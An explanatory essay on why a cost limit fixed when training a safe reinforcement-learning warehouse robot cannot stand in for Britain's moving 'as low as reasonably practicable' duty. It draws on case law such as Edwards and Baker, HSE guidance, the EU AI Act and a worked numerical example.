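# Why a cost limit fixed in training cannot stand in for a moving standard of good practice

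## The legal duty and the training constraint

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a standard in British health and safety law. It requires whoever creates a risk, called the duty holder, to keep reducing it until any further reduction would take a sacrifice grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The law sets no figure at which the duty ends. What a duty holder must do depends on how large the risk is and which control measures (anything that reduces a risk, such as a guard, a sensor or a speed cap) exist.

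In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score, which counts unwanted outcomes, and a limit on that score, which engineers usually fix before training starts.

The legal duty and the training constraint both apply when a company puts a trained machine among people. In a warehouse where wheeled robots share aisles with human pickers, for example, the engineers can show that harmful contacts stayed under the limit set in training. But an inspector who arrives after an injury will ask whether the company met its legal duty to the pickers, and the company will be tempted to cite the training limit instead.

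### Weighing risk against sacrifice

The accepted meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side, which had no timber or lining to support it, fell and killed him. According to a case summary published by the advice charity CASCAIDr in 2017, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure. Their only defence was to prove that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

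Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets the burden by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should weigh less as the risk grows.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, based its principles for inspectors on these two passages because the courts have offered little else. Under these principles, the sacrifice includes the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, any lost productivity, and any shutdown needed to fit it, minus whatever the duty holder gains. It does not include the duty holder's ability to pay, so a struggling firm faces the same test as a rich one. Where several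 options pass, HSE expects the duty holder to choose the one that leaves the least risk, and it will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains to new staff, the duty holder must adopt a measure unless they can show that its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. A measure can therefore be required even when its costs exceed its benefits. The guide gives two deliberately easy cases: spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Most real decisions fall between these two, and HSE offers no formula for them.

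Parliament made the test general in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as calling for the same tests as ALARP. Section 3 extends the protection to other people the business may affect, such as a lorry driver visiting the warehouse. Section 6 places duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies equipment for use at work. For the robot's maker, these include testing the machine and sending customers revised information if a serious risk comes to light.

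Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the accused in a prosecution must prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". A company with no record of the measures it considered and rejected is therefore at a disadvantage.

### Three regions of risk

This weighing is part of the tolerability of risk framework, which HSE first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the framework to every hazard under the Act, but gives indicative boundaries only for the risk of death.

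| Region | Individual risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed in the wider interest of society | The activity stops, whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder can bring the risk down or exceptional reasons justify keeping it |
| Tolerable | Between those figures and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the duty holder keeps the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically |
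| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually press for more, but any reasonably practicable measure remains due |

A company whose workers face a yearly risk of death below the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 has shown only that its activity may continue. It must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and this duty applies even in the lowest region of risk. The upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in British construction, a dangerous industry, the fatality rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, or about one-twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE describes the limits as guidelines to be used with common sense, and warns that the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk shifts as standards and public expectations change.

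HSE still relies on the 2001 framework and states that its principles have not changed. It stresses that the framework explains how the regulator reaches decisions and is not guidance for duty holders. HSE is reviewing the inspectors' guidelines on ALARP, which also date from 2001.

### Good practice as the usual yardstick

Duty holders and inspectors usually compare the controls in place with good practice. By this HSE means the standards of risk control that it accepts as enough to meet the law, provided that the duty holder applies them properly to a case they fit. Few duty holders work through the Edwards computation from scratch. HSE decides what counts as good practice by seeking consensus among employers, trade unions, suppliers, safety professionals and others. A duty holder who wants to do something different has to satisfy HSE that the alternative controls the risk at least as well.

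A practice counts as good practice only if HSE recognises it as such. HSE warns its inspectors that a habit shared by an entire industry may still fall short. An unusually strict standard does not bind everyone just because a few ambitious employers have adopted it. HSE also keeps the standards it recognises under review, since new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

Sometimes no recognized good practice covers the case, and HSE gives new technology as an example. The duty holder then follows existing good practice as far as it applies, asks what more could reduce the risk, and works from first principles to compare the risk reduction from each further measure with the sacrifice it requires. Common sense or professional judgment is often enough for this comparison. For a new technology with potentially serious consequences, HSE may want a formal analysis that expresses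 both the risk reduction and the sacrifice in money, though even then the result only informs the judgment.

### Where the duty binds

ALARP binds duty holders under the 1974 Act and the many regulations based on it. The British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* restates the duty for the nuclear industry. Mondaq's *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?* describes a similar obligation in Australia to eliminate or minimize risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Some British regulations that began as European directives set a different standard.

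HSE, the regulator, takes the view that the 1974 Act applies to AI as it does to any other technology, because the Act sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, and put controls in place to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's board was told in January 2026 that the existing framework already requires duty holders to identify and manage workplace risks from AI. The courts have the final say on what the Act requires, but an employer would be unwise to assume that it doesn't cover AI.

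Good practice for a learned policy is much less clear. HSE plans new guidance on AI for 2026/27 and hopes that, as benchmarks develop, AI will become a risk like any other. For now, the operator of a learning robot probably has to do more weighing from first principles than someone fitting a guard to a saw. Local authorities generally enforce the law in warehouses, so the inspector may not come from HSE.

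Outside such laws, organizations may choose to use ALARP as a template. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models already use a related tool, the safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace it to the British nuclear industry of 1965 and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. They also complain that these developers have left out much of what made safety cases work, above all their use throughout a system's life. Writing a safety case under its own policy does not make a developer subject to the British duty.

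### The constrained Markov decision process

The engineers' ceiling belongs to a standard formal model. A Markov decision process describes a system that acts step by step. At each step t, the warehouse robot is in a state s_t, which covers its position, speed and load, and what its sensors detect in the aisle. It takes an action a_t, such as turning or braking, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The robot also receives a reward r_t, such as 1 for each item it delivers. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

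The constrained version adds a cost c_t, which we set to 1 for each harmful contact with a person and 0 at every step without one. The term can confuse readers who know it from the law, where cost means the duty holder's sacrifice. In reinforcement learning, the cost function counts the harm, and the sacrifice appears, if it appears at all, as lost reward. For example, a robot that slows down near people delivers less.

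Three quantities complete the model. J_R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, here the average number of deliveries per shift. J_C(π) is the expected total cost, the average number of harmful contacts per shift. The cost limit d is the highest value of J_C(π) that the engineers will allow. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out the same problem in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using ε for the limit. They also multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is usually slightly below 1, so that later events count for less. A plain total is easier to follow over a single shift.

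Suppose d is 0.01, or one harmful contact per hundred shifts. Because the limit applies to an average, a contact on any particular shift does not breach it. If one policy averages 500 deliveries and 0.009 contacts per shift, and a slower, more careful policy averages 495 deliveries and 0.002 contacts, both satisfy the limit. The faster policy is therefore the better solution, despite its extra contacts.

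A common way to enforce the limit during training is a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that works as a price on harm. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value of

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

With λ at 1,000, one harmful contact counts as much as 1,000 lost deliveries. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates its harmful contacts per shift. If the estimate is above d, λ rises and the next round of training pushes harder towards caution. If it is below d, λ falls, but never below zero. The policy and λ keep changing together until, ideally, λ is just high enough to hold the limit.

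When the multiplier λ is 1,000, the careful policy scores higher than the faster one, at 495 − 2 = 493 against 500 − 9 = 491 (the term in d is the same for both). But the careful policy's contacts are well below the limit, so λ keeps falling, and once it drops below about 714 the faster policy scores higher. The multiplier has no further role after training, and the robot goes to work with the policy alone.

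Somebody has to choose d, because the mathematics does not determine it. In research, the choice has often been a convention. When OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in 2019, its experiments used a limit of 25 per episode. Later researchers often kept that number so that they could compare algorithms on equal terms, which was a sensible reason but unrelated to how many injuries anyone should accept.

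Suppose instead that the warehouse's engineers choose d far more carefully, basing it on a thorough risk assessment and the good practice of the day, and the robot stays within it. Does that show that the company has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable? If it does when the robot is first deployed, how long does that remain true?

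## Establishing what was known and practicable, and when

How long the warehouse company's case remains valid depends on when the company knew, or ought to have known, of a hazard or a way to control it. An inspector or a court will want to establish this date, called the date of knowledge. British courts have long experience of doing so in industrial disease cases, where harm builds up over decades while the science and the safeguards change.

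Industrial deafness is a useful example because noise can be measured, and for years most employers treated a single noise level as the limit of their duty. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011) sets out the history in detail, along with two earlier judgments on which the courts' method rests. All three were claims for compensation, not prosecutions. But Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment in Baker, thought that the criteria for reasonable practicability must largely match those for an employer's ordinary duty of care. When the risk was known and precautions were practicable therefore matters for ALARP too.

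### Keeping abreast of knowledge

*Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) concerned a factory worker who developed cancer of the scrotum and died after mineral oil had soaked through his clothes to his skin day after day. His employer knew of the risk but had not warned its workers or arranged regular medical examinations.

Mr Justice Swanwick measured the company against a "reasonable and prudent employer, taking positive thought for the safety of his workers". Such an employer may follow a recognized, long-standing practice that has caused no mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. The employer must keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. An employer who knows more than average about the risk may have to take more than average precautions.

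The test requires an employer to revisit its decisions, at least in a field where knowledge is changing, as it clearly is for robots with learned policies. The employer doesn't have to know everything.

### The year in which inaction became a breach

The claimants in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984) were fitters and labourers from the shipyards of north-east England, some of whom had started work in the 1930s. Everyone in the trade knew that the noise damaged hearing, and employers had long regarded deafness as part of the job. Mr Justice Mustill therefore had to decide when employers should have begun to act on a risk that was already well known.

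He asked by what date a reasonable employer would have identified the problem, seen that it could be solved and found a possible solution. The employer would then need time to weigh the advantages and drawbacks, buy ear protectors, persuade the men to wear them, try the system out and put it into full effect.

The years around the Second World War were too early. An ear protector called the V-51R came on to the British market in 1951, but Mustill thought that even then only a really enlightened employer would have started to ask whether something could be done. By 1973, though, the problem and several ways of tackling it had been well known for years. Mustill needed a date by which employers both should have known about the hazard and could have done something about it, and he settled on 1963. The Ministry of Labour published a booklet called *Noise and the Worker* that year, after which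 employers had no excuse for ignorance, and they could already buy reasonably effective ear muffs.

The date directly affected how much compensation the men received. According to legalguide.ie, an Irish legal website, much of each man's hearing loss came before 1963, and he could recover compensation only for the further loss after that. If a fitter did the same job amid the same noise in 1962 and 1964, his employer was in breach only in 1964.

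Mustill was also careful not to ask too much of employers, and said that courts should be slow to blame one for "not ploughing a lone furrow". He warned that the documents picked out for a trial had originally appeared among so many others that even a conscientious employer was bound to miss some. Research on reinforcement learning is similarly hard to keep up with.

### Baker and the 90-decibel limit

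Mrs Baker went to work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For the next 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 dB(A), averaged over an eight-hour day. (The "A" means the measurement gives more weight to the frequencies the ear hears best.) She suffered a slight hearing loss, and the noise contributed slightly to her tinnitus. The trial judge valued the two together at £5,000. Her claim was one of seven test cases for the knitting industry.

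Her employer's defence relied on the noise limit in a Code of Practice published by the Department of Employment in 1972, which was 90 dB(A) for eight hours' steady noise. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so 90 dB(A) carries about three times the sound energy of 85. The Code described the limit as a maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one, and stated that keeping to it was not guaranteed to remove all risk. The courts had to decide whether an employer who stayed below 90 dB(A) had done enough and, if so, until what date.

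| Date | What happened | What the judges made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | The Ministry of Labour publishes *Noise and the Worker*, with a rough guide level equal to about 90 dB(A) | In Thompson, shipyards that offer no protection are in breach from this year |
| 1970 | Burns and Robinson publish their research on noise and hearing, and suggest a limit no higher than 90 dB(A) | It becomes the scientific basis of the Code |
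| 1972 | The Code of Practice appears, with its limit of 90 dB(A) | For the majority in Baker, an average employer may rely on it until the late 1980s |
| July 1976 | A British Standard, BS 5330, gives a way to estimate hearing loss from noise, including noise below 90 dB(A) | For the two dissenting judges, employers should now work out the risk and act, and are negligent from the late 1970s if they don't |
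| January 1978 | Employers have had time to use the Standard and supply ear protectors | The Court of Appeal dates the breach of the Factories Act from here; the Supreme Court reverses this |
| 1982 | The European Commission proposes a general limit of 85 dB(A), which it withdraws in 1984 | The Court of Appeal gives this weight; Lord Mance points out that it was only a proposal |
| Start of 1983 | Managers at two large firms, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, understand the risk below 90 dB(A) | These two firms should begin to act |
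| Start of 1985 | Two years have passed | The same two firms become liable |
| 1986 to 1988 | A European directive requires employers to make ear protectors available above 85 dB(A), and British authorities consult on it | An average employer should now know that the Code is no longer enough |
| 1 January 1990 | The Noise at Work Regulations 1989 come into force | Average employers, including Mrs Baker's, become liable |

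The standard continued to tighten. Regulations made in 2005 limited workers' noise exposure to 87 dB(A) and required employers to provide hearing protectors on request to anyone exposed to 80 dB(A) or more.

Mrs Baker lost by three votes to two. Part of her case rested on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep every workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had held that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. Lord Mance disagreed: "There is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety." A court must judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time, and by those standards Mrs Baker's factory was safe. O'Leary notes in *Loud & clear?* that the decision was the Supreme Court's first on industrial deafness and overruled a long-standing authority, *Larner v British Steel*.

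The dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, would have let a court use present knowledge to decide whether a workplace had been safe. But they accepted that reasonable practicability depends on what the employer knew or should have known at the time, because an employer cannot reasonably take steps against a danger it could not have been expected to know about. The majority agreed about reasonable practicability, although they did not need the point to decide the case. Because ALARP uses the same test, this agreement matters more for ALARP than the disagreement over "safe".

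### How far an official number protects

Baker is the best precedent for defending a fixed limit. Employers who stayed below 90 dB(A) avoided liability for most of two decades, even though it was clear from the Code that some risk remained below that level. The trial judge had also found that cost was never a good reason to refuse workers voluntary ear protection.

Employers took the 90 dB(A) figure from a Code that an expert committee had drafted and a government department had published, and inspectors concentrated their advice and enforcement on the same figure. Lord Dyson, in the majority, still said that following a code would be no defence if lobbying had weakened it, if the whole field had become apathetic, or if the code had fallen behind the latest technology and science. Once an employer knows, or ought to know, that official guidance is out of date, the employer can no longer rely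 on it. A cost limit d that engineers chose for their own robot has much less authority from the start than the Code had.

Lord Kerr's objection to the employers' evidence applies closely to a cost limit fixed in training. One consulting engineer had told the trial judge that he advised clients on how to comply with the Code. If they had asked how to avoid foreseeable risk to their workers, he would have had to tell them that some workers would still lose a little hearing. Lord Kerr thought the second question was the right and obvious one to ask. A robotics team that reports only whether J_C(π) stayed below d has also answered only the question about compliance. The majority would accept that answer if the number came from clear official guidance, but no such guidance yet gives a figure for d.

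### Employers who know more than average

Courtaulds and Pretty Polly became liable five years before Mrs Baker's employer, largely because their own staff and managers had understood the risk. In the first half of 1983, the legal department and medical officer at Courtaulds recommended ear protectors for everyone exposed to between 85 and 90 dB(A). At Pretty Polly, a memorandum of December 1982 estimated the risk of hearing damage after 40 years as 10% for workers exposed to 85 dB(A) and 21% for those exposed to 90 dB(A). Its author added that a company wanting zero risk should expose nobody to more than 80 dB(A).

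The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive to treat firms with safety departments more harshly than firms that "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance would have spared the two firms this harsher treatment, because he thought they had found no new facts and had merely taken a stricter view of the old ones. Lord Dyson replied that a firm which has concluded for itself that a limit is no longer acceptable must act on that conclusion. Lord Mance's position did not win a majority, so the earlier date stood.

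Suppose an engineer at the warehouse company writes in a memo that a new proximity sensor would prevent most of the remaining contacts. Because of that memo, the company could be treated as having known about the sensor's benefit earlier than a competitor that only rents the same robots. Keeping such findings out of writing would not protect the company, because the test also covers what it ought to have known.

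### Time to act

An employer who learns of a better safeguard has some time to adopt it before being in breach. The trial judge in Baker allowed two years to set up a programme of hearing protection, with information and instruction for the workers. The Court of Appeal cut this to between six and nine months, and the Supreme Court restored the two years. Lord Mance said that if Courtaulds had counted as an average employer, he would have given it no more than nine months, because it had already surveyed its factories and knew where the problem was.

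The right period therefore depends on how much work remains. A robot's operator can lower a speed cap in an afternoon and could hardly justify taking two years. A retrained policy needs testing before it is used around pickers, and a court would probably allow time for that.

A moving standard does leave honest employers unsure what the law requires of them. The courts gave Mrs Baker's employer three different dates: January 1978 under the Factories Act, late 1983 for negligence in the Court of Appeal's view, and finally January 1990. The company could not have known for certain which was right until 2011. Lord Saville thought the stricter views in the case owed a good deal to hindsight.

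A duty holder can reduce the guesswork by keeping a dated file of the guidance in force, the hazards and control measures it knew about, what each measure would have cost, what it decided and when it acted. The file should also include incidents, since companies often learn of hazards from them. Courts assemble the same kind of history afterwards, usually from worse material. In *Industrial Deafness*, Acton reviewed what an ordinary reasonable and prudent employer could have found out about noise before 1972. As recently as March 2024, in a judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal gave a separate section to the development of the literature before dismissing two claimants' appeals.

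### Why good practice changes

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) gives inspectors five reasons why good practice may change. The examples here apply these reasons to the warehouse.

- **New technology** improves control of the risk. A new sensor might detect a crouching picker whom the old one missed.
- **Lower costs** bring a known measure within reach. The sensor might have existed for years at a price that only car makers would pay.
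- **New management practices** change how people organize the work. Warehouses might learn to schedule robots and pickers in the same aisle at different times.
- **New knowledge of the hazard** shows that it is worse than people thought, or different. Researchers might find that light but repeated knocks cause lasting injury.
- **Changed acceptability** means that people will no longer put up with the level of risk that existing good practice leaves.

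The last reason is easy to overlook because it requires no technical change. Lord Clarke observed in Baker that the science of noise had scarcely changed since 1970. Industry and its regulators had come to take a different view of how much risk an employer could disregard. A company that only checks research journals for better algorithms could miss such a change.

HSE expects duty holders to keep their risks and the relevant good practice under review. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE circular for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants, states this most clearly, describing a "continuing duty" to take account of changing circumstances, advances in technology and new knowledge. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under the regulations on major accident hazards, explains that the purpose of a periodic review is to find out whether new knowledge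 or techniques call for further controls. Neither text sets an interval. A yearly review may be plenty for a stair rail but far too infrequent for a robot whose maker releases new software every month.

### Starting from the present situation

HSE tells its inspectors to measure both the risk reduction and the sacrifice of a possible improvement from the present situation. Suppose the robots now cause 0.01 harmful contacts per shift, down from 0.05 two years ago, and a new sensor would reduce that to 0.004. The benefit to weigh is the further fall of 0.006. The earlier improvement doesn't count in the company's favour, however much it spent.

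However, old equipment does not always have to match new. If a standards body raises a standard, HSE expects the duty holder to examine existing plant and upgrade it where that is reasonably practicable. Fitting a safeguard to an existing machine may cost more than designing it into a new one, and the installation may itself be dangerous. The machine may also be close to retirement. An older robot can therefore lawfully carry more risk than a new one, provided that the company has also considered partial solutions and other measures.

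Under HSE's general principles, a duty holder may also relax controls when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains ALARP. In its stricter circular on major hazards, HSE wrote that relaxation "will be exceptional" and gave two examples: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. The warehouse could make a good case for raising the speed cap if it moved its pickers out of the robots' aisles altogether, but not if it just wanted more deliveries per shift.

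### Hindsight and the next day's work

A court will not use later knowledge to condemn what a company did earlier. But each day the company continues to operate is new conduct, which must meet the standard of that day.

Suppose the warehouse puts its robots to work in January 2025, after a careful assessment. In January 2026 a supplier starts selling an affordable sensor that stops a robot before it touches anyone. If a robot injured a picker in June 2025, the company is not at fault for lacking the sensor, because nobody sold one then. But if a robot injures another picker in December 2026, the company has to explain why it still had not fitted one. The robot, its policy and the cost limit d may be identical on both dates.

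The new sensor therefore does not prove the original decision wrong, but even a sound original decision does not excuse the company in December 2026. The court divided the Thompson claimants' compensation at 1963 for this reason. Another example is a case about vibrating tools at British Rail Engineering, published on BAILII, a free online library of judgments. Knowledge of the danger changed while the men worked there, so the court had to decide when the company should have realised the risk and what it owed its workers from then on.

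### The state of the British guidance

Several of HSE's own texts are also no longer current. By June 2025 HSE was referring readers to the National Archives for the inspectors' guidelines under review, which it calls historical. It has also withdrawn both circulars on major hazards, SPC/Permissioning/37 and SPC/Permissioning/39, and named no replacement in the withdrawal notices.

The duty to keep up with developments rests on the 1974 Act and on judgments such as Stokes, so it remains when HSE withdraws a circular. But a safety case that quotes "relaxation will be exceptional" as current policy would be wrong. Anyone writing a safety case should give the date and status of each text and check HSE's website for anything newer.

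### "State of the art" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets a standard that moves with time. Under Article 8, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to meet the Act's requirements in light of "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". Article 9 requires risk management to continue throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating.

The phrase "generally acknowledged" has some of the same effect as Mustill's lone furrow, in that one laboratory's promising result would not normally change what every provider must do. The harder question is how much a provider must spend on a generally acknowledged measure. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. Read literally, this resembles the "physically possible"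 standard that Lord Justice Asquith distinguished from reasonable practicability in Edwards. It does not expressly provide for weighing risk against money, time and trouble.

The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino raised this problem while the Act was still a draft. They considered the European Commission's proposal that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable if read narrowly, and preferred European Parliament amendments that introduced reasonableness. Article 9 of the final Act covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Reasonableness therefore affects which risks are covered, but the text does not clearly apply it to the cost of each measure.

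A provider could argue that the word "acceptable" in "acceptable risk" and the general EU principle of proportionality still allow cost to be considered. That seems the more workable reading, but the courts have not settled it. So a company that sells the same robot in Britain and the EU should not assume that one file will satisfy both. A calculation of gross disproportion may justify leaving out a sensor under British law, but an EU regulator might reply that the sensor was technically feasible.

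## What a fixed cost limit does when better safeguards arrive

When a better sensor raises the standard the company must meet, the robots' policy and the cost limit d stay the same until engineers change them. If the engineers retrain the robots but keep the old limit, the sensor may not make the pickers any safer.

### What stays fixed after training

Before training starts, engineers choose the cost function, the cost limit, the training conditions, and the robot's sensors and available actions. These stay fixed until someone changes them, so any of them can fall short if the legal standard rises.

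The cost function determines which harms count. In the warehouse, somebody has already decided how hard a knock must be to count as harmful. If lighter knocks turn out to cause injury too, the company's duty will eventually cover them, but the policy will still treat them as harmless.

A cost function can also leave out a harm from the start. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing methods of safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a robot pushes a block to a goal. Only the robot's own contact with a hazard adds to the cost, and the block can pass through hazards freely. This simplification is sensible in a simulator, but a warehouse robot that learned to push trolleys this way could stay within its cost limit while its trolleys ran into people.

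Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that the standard model treats costs as fixed, so constraining a new harm later means retraining the policy from scratch, even if the reward hasn't changed. They offer a quicker method but have tested it only in a simple two-dimensional grid world.

The limit d sets how much of the counted harm is acceptable. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe in each of their eight tasks if its cost per episode stays below 25, although a unit of cost can stand for a foot touching the floor in one task and excessive speed in another. At the easiest level, two of the tasks are so mild that even a policy trained with no regard for cost stayed under 25. A company can choose its own d much more carefully, but it will still reflect what people accepted when the engineers chose it. If people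 later become less tolerant of the risk, as happened with factory noise, d will not change.

Training conditions include the aisle layout, the loads, and how many people walk about and how they behave. If the company doubles its night shift, the same policy may cause more contacts. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, generally favour constraints, but they accept that a model can satisfy one on its training data and break it in use. Because J_C(π) is an average, it can also hide a change that matters in law. HSE tells inspectors to assess risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed. If one picker now spends every shift beside the robots, J_C(π) may hardly change while that picker's risk multiplies.

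*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), by Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work at HSE, studies a program that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It compares three arrangements: a human inspector checks every image, the program works alone, or the program passes the most serious suspected defects to the inspector. If porosity is the only defect present, the mixed arrangement has the lowest expected cost when more than 82.4% of the welds are sound. If cracking is the only defect, that threshold rises to 87.2%. A site where 85% of welds are sound would therefore need to change its arrangement if the typical defect changed from porosity to cracking, even though the program had not changed.

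A policy's sensors and actions are also fixed. The simplest robot in CRAX takes in 62 numbers at each step and outputs 2. A new sensor would supply a 63rd number, which the policy cannot use until engineers alter and retrain it. The sensors also affect how safely a robot can do a given amount of work. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual sensor readings with camera images in three navigation tasks, the methods earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the cost limit. The lowest risk achievable with one set of sensors may therefore be needlessly high with another.

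### A sensor that halves the harm

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a better safeguard meets an old limit. Suppose the warehouse's fleet works 2,500 robot shifts a year. A limit of 0.01 harmful contacts per shift then allows 25 contacts a year, which happens to match the research convention. Let c be the number of contacts a year and R the output, on a scale where present output is 100. Assume that the best policy at each level of contact achieves

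R = 20√c.

With d = 25, the output is 20 × 5 = 100.

Because of the square root, driving faster increases both output and contacts, but with diminishing returns. Tomilin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained one method, PPO-Lagrangian, with different limits. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. In the warehouse example, the same tightening would reduce output by about 23 units, and the same loosening would increase it by about 18.

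Now a supplier offers a sensor that works a separate emergency stop. It halves the contacts that any given way of driving causes, and we assume that the stops take up no noticeable time. Driving that used to cause 2c contacts now causes c, so the best achievable output becomes

R = 20√(2c).

If the company fits the sensor and doesn't change the policy, the robots drive as before, contacts fall to 12.5 a year, and output stays at 100. Without the sensor, the company could have reached 12.5 contacts only by slowing the robots until output dropped to 71.

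But if the engineers also retrain the policy, perhaps for some unrelated reason, and keep d at 25, the best policy within that limit delivers 20√50, or about 141. The robots drive faster until they cause 25 contacts a year again, so the whole safety gain is converted into output. The pickers are as likely to be hit as they were before the company bought the sensor, and they may be hit harder, which a count of contacts would not reveal.

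Retraining can produce this outcome without anyone choosing it. When it begins, contacts are well below the limit, so the multiplier λ falls and the policy speeds up until the estimated cost is back at 25. The engineers can then truthfully report that the robots meet the same safety limit as before.

In practice, algorithms do not always use their full cost allowance. In *CRAX*, SACLag settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks with a limit of 25. But researchers tend to see an unused allowance as a fault. Tomilin and colleagues describe some cautious policies as ones that "underutilize the available safety budget", and they award a win on each task to the policy with the highest reward among those below 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise compares rewards only among methods that meet a limit of 25 on Safety Gymnasium,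 another popular benchmark.

This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but a company should be careful about choosing one by its wins. P3O, one of the two methods that Tomilin and colleagues consider strongest, won 8 of 24 tests and exceeded the limit in 7, while PPO-Lagrangian won 2 and exceeded it in only 1. Both counts treat a cost of 24 the same as a cost of 2.

### What ALARP requires of the gain

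ALARP starts from the present situation, here 25 contacts a year and an output of 100. Fitting the sensor without changing the driving would remove 12.5 of those contacts, and the only sacrifice would be the price of buying, fitting and running it. Unless that price is grossly disproportionate to the reduction, the company must fit the sensor and keep contacts at the lower level. Retraining to 25 contacts would be more profitable, but HSE's inspectors may not accept a less protective option on that ground.

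The company could reasonably object that a better sensor justifies a higher speed. Keeping the robots at their old speed gives up 41 units of output, and lost productivity counts as part of the sacrifice. Duty holders may also sometimes relax controls when circumstances change.

HSE's wording makes that difficult. It counts only losses that result directly from introducing the measure, such as lost output when a guard makes a machine less efficient. A robot with the new sensor delivers as much as it did before. The company has never had the extra 41 units, so going without them is not a loss compared with the present situation. A court might take a more generous view, because the judgment in *Edwards* describes the sacrifice in broad terms. But the company would have to argue openly that the 41 units count as a sacrifice, and staying within d does not support that argument.

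The objection is stronger if the sensor is very expensive. HSE subtracts the duty holder's own benefits from the cost of a measure. Suppose the sensor's cost would be grossly disproportionate if output stayed at 100, so the company could lawfully refuse to buy it. The company might instead fit the sensor and retrain the robots so that they cause 18 contacts a year and output rises to 120. The extra output would help pay for the sensor, and there would be seven fewer contacts a year than before. Turning part of a safety gain into output can thus leave the pickers better off than if the sensor had not been fitted. The company would still need figures to justify 18, and it could not get them from the old limit of 25.

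### Would a fixed price on cost adapt?

Some engineers would blame the limit and suggest a fixed price on cost instead. Training would then look for the policy that maximizes R − pc, where the price p stays constant, unlike the multiplier λ. This has some legal appeal because the price sets how much output the company is prepared to give up to prevent one contact, which resembles the weighing of sacrifice against risk in *Edwards*. The price also applies to every contact, so even a robot with very few contacts gains something by avoiding one more.

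Before the sensor arrives, a penalty of 2 per contact gives the same result as a limit of 25 contacts a year. At c contacts a year, allowing one more adds about 10/√c to output, which equals 2 when c is 25. Driving faster is therefore worthwhile until contacts reach 25 a year, and beyond that it is better to slow down.

With the sensor that halves contacts, one extra contact allows about 10√2/√c more output. This falls to 2 only when c reaches 50, where output is 200. The fixed price therefore leads to twice as many contacts as before the company had the sensor, whereas the fixed limit would at least have kept them at 25. Contacts rise under the fixed price because fast driving now causes fewer of them, so each contact comes with more output and more contacts are worth accepting at the same price.

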